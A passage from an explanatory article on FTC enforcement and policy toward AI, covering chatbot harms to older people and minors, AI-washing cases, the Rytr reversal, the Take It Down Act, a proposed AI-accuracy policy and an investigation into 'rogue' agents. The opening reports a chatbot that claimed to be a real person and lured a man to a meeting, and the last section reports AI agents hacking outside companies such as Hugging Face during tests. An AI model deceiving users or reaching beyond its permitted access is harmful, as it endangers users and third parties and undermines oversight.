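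The senators' main example was Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey whose ability to focus had declined after a stroke. A chatbot repeatedly assured him it was a real person and gave him an address where they could meet. He suffered fatal injuries on the way there. The senators also worried about scammers who use chatbots to write convincing phishing emails. They acknowledged that AI can help older people live independently. They asked for a briefing by 27 February, but there is no known public reply from the FTC.

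### New York's law

In June 2026 Feiner reported in The Verge that New York's legislature had just passed a bill on companion chatbots and minors. The bill would restrict companies from letting teenagers use chatbots that suggest they are human, she wrote, and it followed lawsuits alleging that chatbots had coaxed teenagers toward suicide or self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reported that the state Assembly had passed it unanimously.

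Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October. The law bans 12 categories of unsafe features for users under 18, including encouraging self-harm, having sexual conversations and pretending to be human. LaCasse explained in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must check users' ages and offer at least one method that does not require government identification. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026), and a court could order a company to shut down its chatbot.

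New York has banned certain features in advance, whereas the FTC would have to show that a particular chatbot was deceptive or unfair. Meador opposes New York's approach at the federal level. He thinks the danger to children is "particularly acute", but in an interview for *FTC's Meador sees 'real harm' to kids from AI chatbots* (Miller and Kowarski, 2025), he warned against regulating "an entire industry" in advance. Ferguson hopes the FTC's report will help state legislators decide what to do about chatbots, but New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, before the report is due.

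## What changed at the FTC under Andrew Ferguson?

Under Ferguson, the FTC has continued to sue companies that lie about what their AI can do, but it has abandoned the theory it used against Rytr's review generator. In 2026 it also proposed to treat hidden ideological bias in AI systems as deception, and it opened an investigation into AI agents that had hacked outside companies.

### False claims about AI

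The FTC sued Air AI in August 2025, accusing it of taking millions from small businesses. Air AI sold "conversational AI" that could supposedly replace human customer-service staff. Mufarrige (2026) said in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* that the FTC alleged buyers neither earned the promised profits nor recovered what they had paid. The FTC has since announced a settlement that bans Air AI and its owners from marketing business opportunities. Its earlier settlements with the store sellers in Operation AI Comply imposed the same kind of ban.

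Workado sold a tool that it claimed could detect AI-written text with 98.3% accuracy. The FTC alleged that in the company's own tests the tool was right only 53.2% of the time on non-academic writing. Workado must now have evidence for such claims but, unlike some other companies, it did not have to pay anything. *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (Krawiec, 2026) lists a $1 million settlement with accessiBe, which had exaggerated how well its AI tools could make websites accessible to people with disabilities. Click Profit and its co-defendants faced judgments of more than $20 million, partly because they had falsely claimed to use advanced AI.

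In May 2026 the FTC announced a case accusing Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms of making false claims about a service called "Active Listening". The firms allegedly told small businesses that AI would pick up relevant conversations through people's smart devices and use them to target local advertising, and that these people had "opted in". According to the FTC, the firms had nobody's consent and collected no voice data, but instead bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. The three firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000, which the FTC plans to use for refunds to Cox's customers.

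DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts this as the FTC's thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024. Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone, probably because she uses a broader definition. Enforcement has not slowed by either count.

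Ferguson presents these cases as good for the industry. In April 2026 he told senators that the FTC helps the AI market grow when it pursues "bad actors who undermine innovation through deception." He also argued that the agency should not become a general regulator of AI, Koenig (2026) reported in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*.

### A commission without Democrats

President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, according to Truthout's *Trump's FTC Is Threatening to Punish Big Tech for Woke AI*. When an appeals court blocked one of them, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, from returning, Feiner reported that a lower court had called Slaughter's firing "unlawful". She quoted Slaughter saying that the FTC "isn't doing the job it should be" and that Americans deserved to know why. The Supreme Court ruled in Trump's favor in June 2026, ending the dispute.

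As a result, nobody on the commission publishes a Democratic dissent. Dissents can shape later decisions. Ferguson and Holyoak, then in the minority, objected to the Rytr case in September 2024, and fifteen months later the commission used their objections as its reasons for undoing it.

### The AI Action Plan and the end of the Rytr order

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to make sure its investigations did not rely on theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the agency to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek to change or cancel any that had that effect.

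Feiner and three colleagues at The Verge called the plan a "big gift to the AI industry" and wrote that Trump wanted everyone to use AI as long as he agreed with its output. The FTC went on to act much as this suggested, first freeing an AI company from an order and later turning its attention to the opinions in chatbots' answers.

The FTC set aside the Rytr order on 22 December 2025. It did so on its own initiative, which Krawiec says it appears to have done only once or twice before in two decades. The commission now held that the original complaint had not described a violation of Section 5. It adopted the dissenters' arguments about Rytr's lack of knowledge, the missing evidence of injury and the tool's benefits.

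The commission also quoted Ferguson's dissent, in which he wrote that the earlier approach "threatens to turn honest innovators into lawbreakers". Mufarrige said the decision was meant to reassure the AI industry that the FTC had "turned the page".

Like the dissents, the commission's reasons for canceling the Rytr order are strong on what Rytr knew but weak on injury. The AI Action Plan also allowed the commission to modify orders, which would have been a milder option.

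The FTC still uses the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine, but more narrowly. In the Active Listening case, it charged the two smaller firms under the doctrine for allegedly giving Cox misleading marketing materials. DLA Piper notes that this appears to be the first such charge since the Rytr reversal. A company can still be liable for supplying deceptive material to others, but no longer merely for supplying a tool that could generate it.

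The FTC also has little interest in writing rules on AI. Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that Mufarrige told a privacy conference on 27 January 2026 that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's rulemaking plans. In March he said that he did support narrow rules based on strong evidence, and the FTC was then considering rules on rental fees and subscriptions. Without a rule, the FTC generally cannot fine an AI company for a first violation.

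### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, gave the FTC a new duty to police how platforms handle nonconsensual intimate images, including realistic fakes made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Failing to comply counts as breaking an FTC rule, so the agency can seek civil penalties for a first violation.

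Feiner argued in *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here* that the law could be "a gift to government censors" and might not help victims of image-based sexual abuse. In a post shortly before the removal duty took effect, she had reported critics' fears that the FTC might enforce it selectively or use it to limit speech.

The law's design makes both fears reasonable. A platform has only two days to decide whether a request is genuine. It risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves an image up, but the law protects it if it removes a lawful image in good faith. The safest policy is therefore to remove almost anything people report, which could include satire or news photographs. The FTC also chooses which platforms to pursue, and the president can now dismiss commissioners who make choices he dislikes.

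The law still gives victims important help, because an intimate image can spread widely within days and they previously had no general federal right to have it removed quickly. Whether the law becomes a tool of censorship will depend on how often platforms remove lawful posts and whether the FTC goes easier on platforms friendly to the administration.

### Is a biased chatbot deceptive?

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump had told the agency to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) gives the deadline as 90 days, so the proposal came almost four months late. Both remaining commissioners voted for it.

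The FTC's theory of deception has four steps:

1. **AI companies promise accuracy.** They do so both "explicitly and implicitly". The FTC's examples include Anthropic's description of its chatbot Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking".
2. **Consumers reasonably believe them.** People expect a chatbot to pursue their own goals and to give the most accurate answer it can.
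3. **A company secretly pursues another goal.** For example, it might train a model to change factual answers to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices".
4. **The difference matters to consumers.** They rely on chatbots for medical, financial and personal advice. The FTC cited a figure from a *Forbes* column that over 90% of users do no further fact-checking.

The proposed policy statement does not cover ordinary mistakes. A developer does not break the law when its chatbot invents a fact because of technical limits, but it might if it misstated how often this happens. A company may also pursue goals other than accuracy if it tells people. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect. A line in the terms of service would probably not be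 enough.

The FTC's main example of a troublesome state law is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The state has rewritten it, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The FTC worries that developers will distort accurate results to avoid liability for discrimination, for example when an employer uses their software to assess job applicants. It says that obeying a state law would be no defense to a charge of deception, and that federal law implicitly overrides a state law that requires companies to deceive people.

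The obvious weakness in this argument is that a company could adjust its software to comply with Colorado's law and tell its users so, which would satisfy both governments. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC might reply that such adjustments are hard to disclose fully, which makes the state law an obstacle to the federal one. But the FTC itself offers disclosure as the way to avoid liability, so it would struggle to persuade a court that disclosure cannot work in Colorado.

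### The objections to the proposal

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), the three groups argue that a language model has no neutral version from which a developer could depart. After its initial training, a model can predict text but is not very useful for answering questions. Developers must train it further, often by having people choose between possible answers, which always involves judging what makes a good answer. An individual fact can be accurate or inaccurate, but the groups say the idea of accuracy makes little sense for a model's behavior as a whole.

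They also argue that the First Amendment protects these judgments. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to display as protected expression. The groups compare the proposal to forcing a newspaper to change its editorial practices or print a government-approved disclaimer because it had promised to report the truth.

The first argument proves less than the groups suggest, because a developer that has to make choices about its model can still lie about them. If a company advertised a chatbot as politically neutral and secretly instructed it to favor one party's candidates, the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case.

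The groups are more persuasive when they accuse the FTC of taking sides. The commission's examples of distortion include correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'", both associated with the left. A future commission could use the same theory against a chatbot's answers on climate change or vaccines, and the groups say they would oppose that too.

In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller objected that the FTC had not identified a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. He also cited as a precedent the agency's 2004 decision not to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, said that judging news content was a task "the First Amendment leaves to the American people".

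The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the assumption that correcting bias makes AI less accurate, an important objection to the FTC's use of Colorado as an example. If a hiring program learned from managers who underrated women, correcting its scores for women could make it better at identifying good employees.

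Critics of state AI laws also had doubts. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (*Public Comment re*, 2026) agreed with the FTC that such laws raise free-speech problems but questioned whether federal regulators should decide what counts as accurate. Sayyed (*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, 2026) thought the proposal addressed a real problem and parts of it were well founded, but other parts departed significantly from the FTC's usual analysis.

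America First Legal, a conservative group founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, urged the FTC to adopt the proposal "in full", according to CyberScoop. The group claims that OpenAI and Anthropic have programmed their models to present progressive values as neutral truth. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to argue that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect.

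That defense works best when a company has made a specific claim that the FTC can test. Workado advertised a percentage, and the FTC could compare it with the company's own results. The FTC has no similar test for whether a chatbot has given the "best" answer about a disputed period of history, because it would first have to decide what an accurate answer was.

The proposal fits one part of Ferguson's position in 2024, when he said AI companies should be held responsible for false claims about their own products. It is harder to reconcile with his Rytr dissent, in which he warned against acting aggressively toward a poorly understood technology and saw a threat to free speech. A policy on the ideological content of chatbots' answers threatens speech more directly than the order against Rytr's review generator did.

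The comment period closed on 31 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) then listed the FTC as processing the responses. There is no known final version. Even a final statement would not bind companies or courts, but developers might change their models to avoid an investigation.

### Who answers for a "rogue" AI?

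In the summer of 2026, companies began to report that AI agents had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, Ferguson suggested that developers who instruct agents in a test should be liable for the harm if a hack results.

Ferguson objected to language that treats AI agents as if they were people, because he thought companies were using it to avoid responsibility. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). He also said the country should try its existing laws before passing new ones.

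Five days later, a senior FTC official said the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC planned to demand information and compel executives to testify, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, which called the investigation the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. The official said that Ferguson had been concerned about the companies before the Hugging Face attack, but that the attack had made the matter more urgent.

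The FTC also planned to question METR, a nonprofit research group that Anthropic and OpenAI had used to investigate their security incidents. The FTC's authority mostly covers for-profit businesses, so METR is more likely to be a source of evidence than a target. None of Feiner's confirmed pieces covers the investigation, the proposed policy statement or the Rytr reversal.

Section 5 does not require the FTC to prove intent, which gives it an advantage over the laws against hacking. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that those laws are poorly suited to AI agents, partly because the main federal one requires a person to have gained access intentionally. The FTC could argue that a developer's careless testing was unfair because the victims could not have avoided the attack. The developer would have trouble defending the test by citing its benefits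 if it could have run the same test safely on isolated computers.

Ferguson's warning fits his Rytr dissent, in which he refused to blame a toolmaker for what its customers might do. In the cybersecurity tests, the developers used their own tools and gave the instructions themselves, so no customer was responsible.

The case would be harder if a customer gave an agent a lawful task and the agent, without being asked to, hacked another company to complete it. Under the standard in Ferguson's dissent, the developer would be liable only if it had reason to know that a customer would use the agent to break the law, and knowing that agents sometimes go wrong might not be enough. The FTC would probably have to argue instead that the developer had released the agent without reasonable safeguards. It has long made similar arguments against companies that failed to protect their customers' data.
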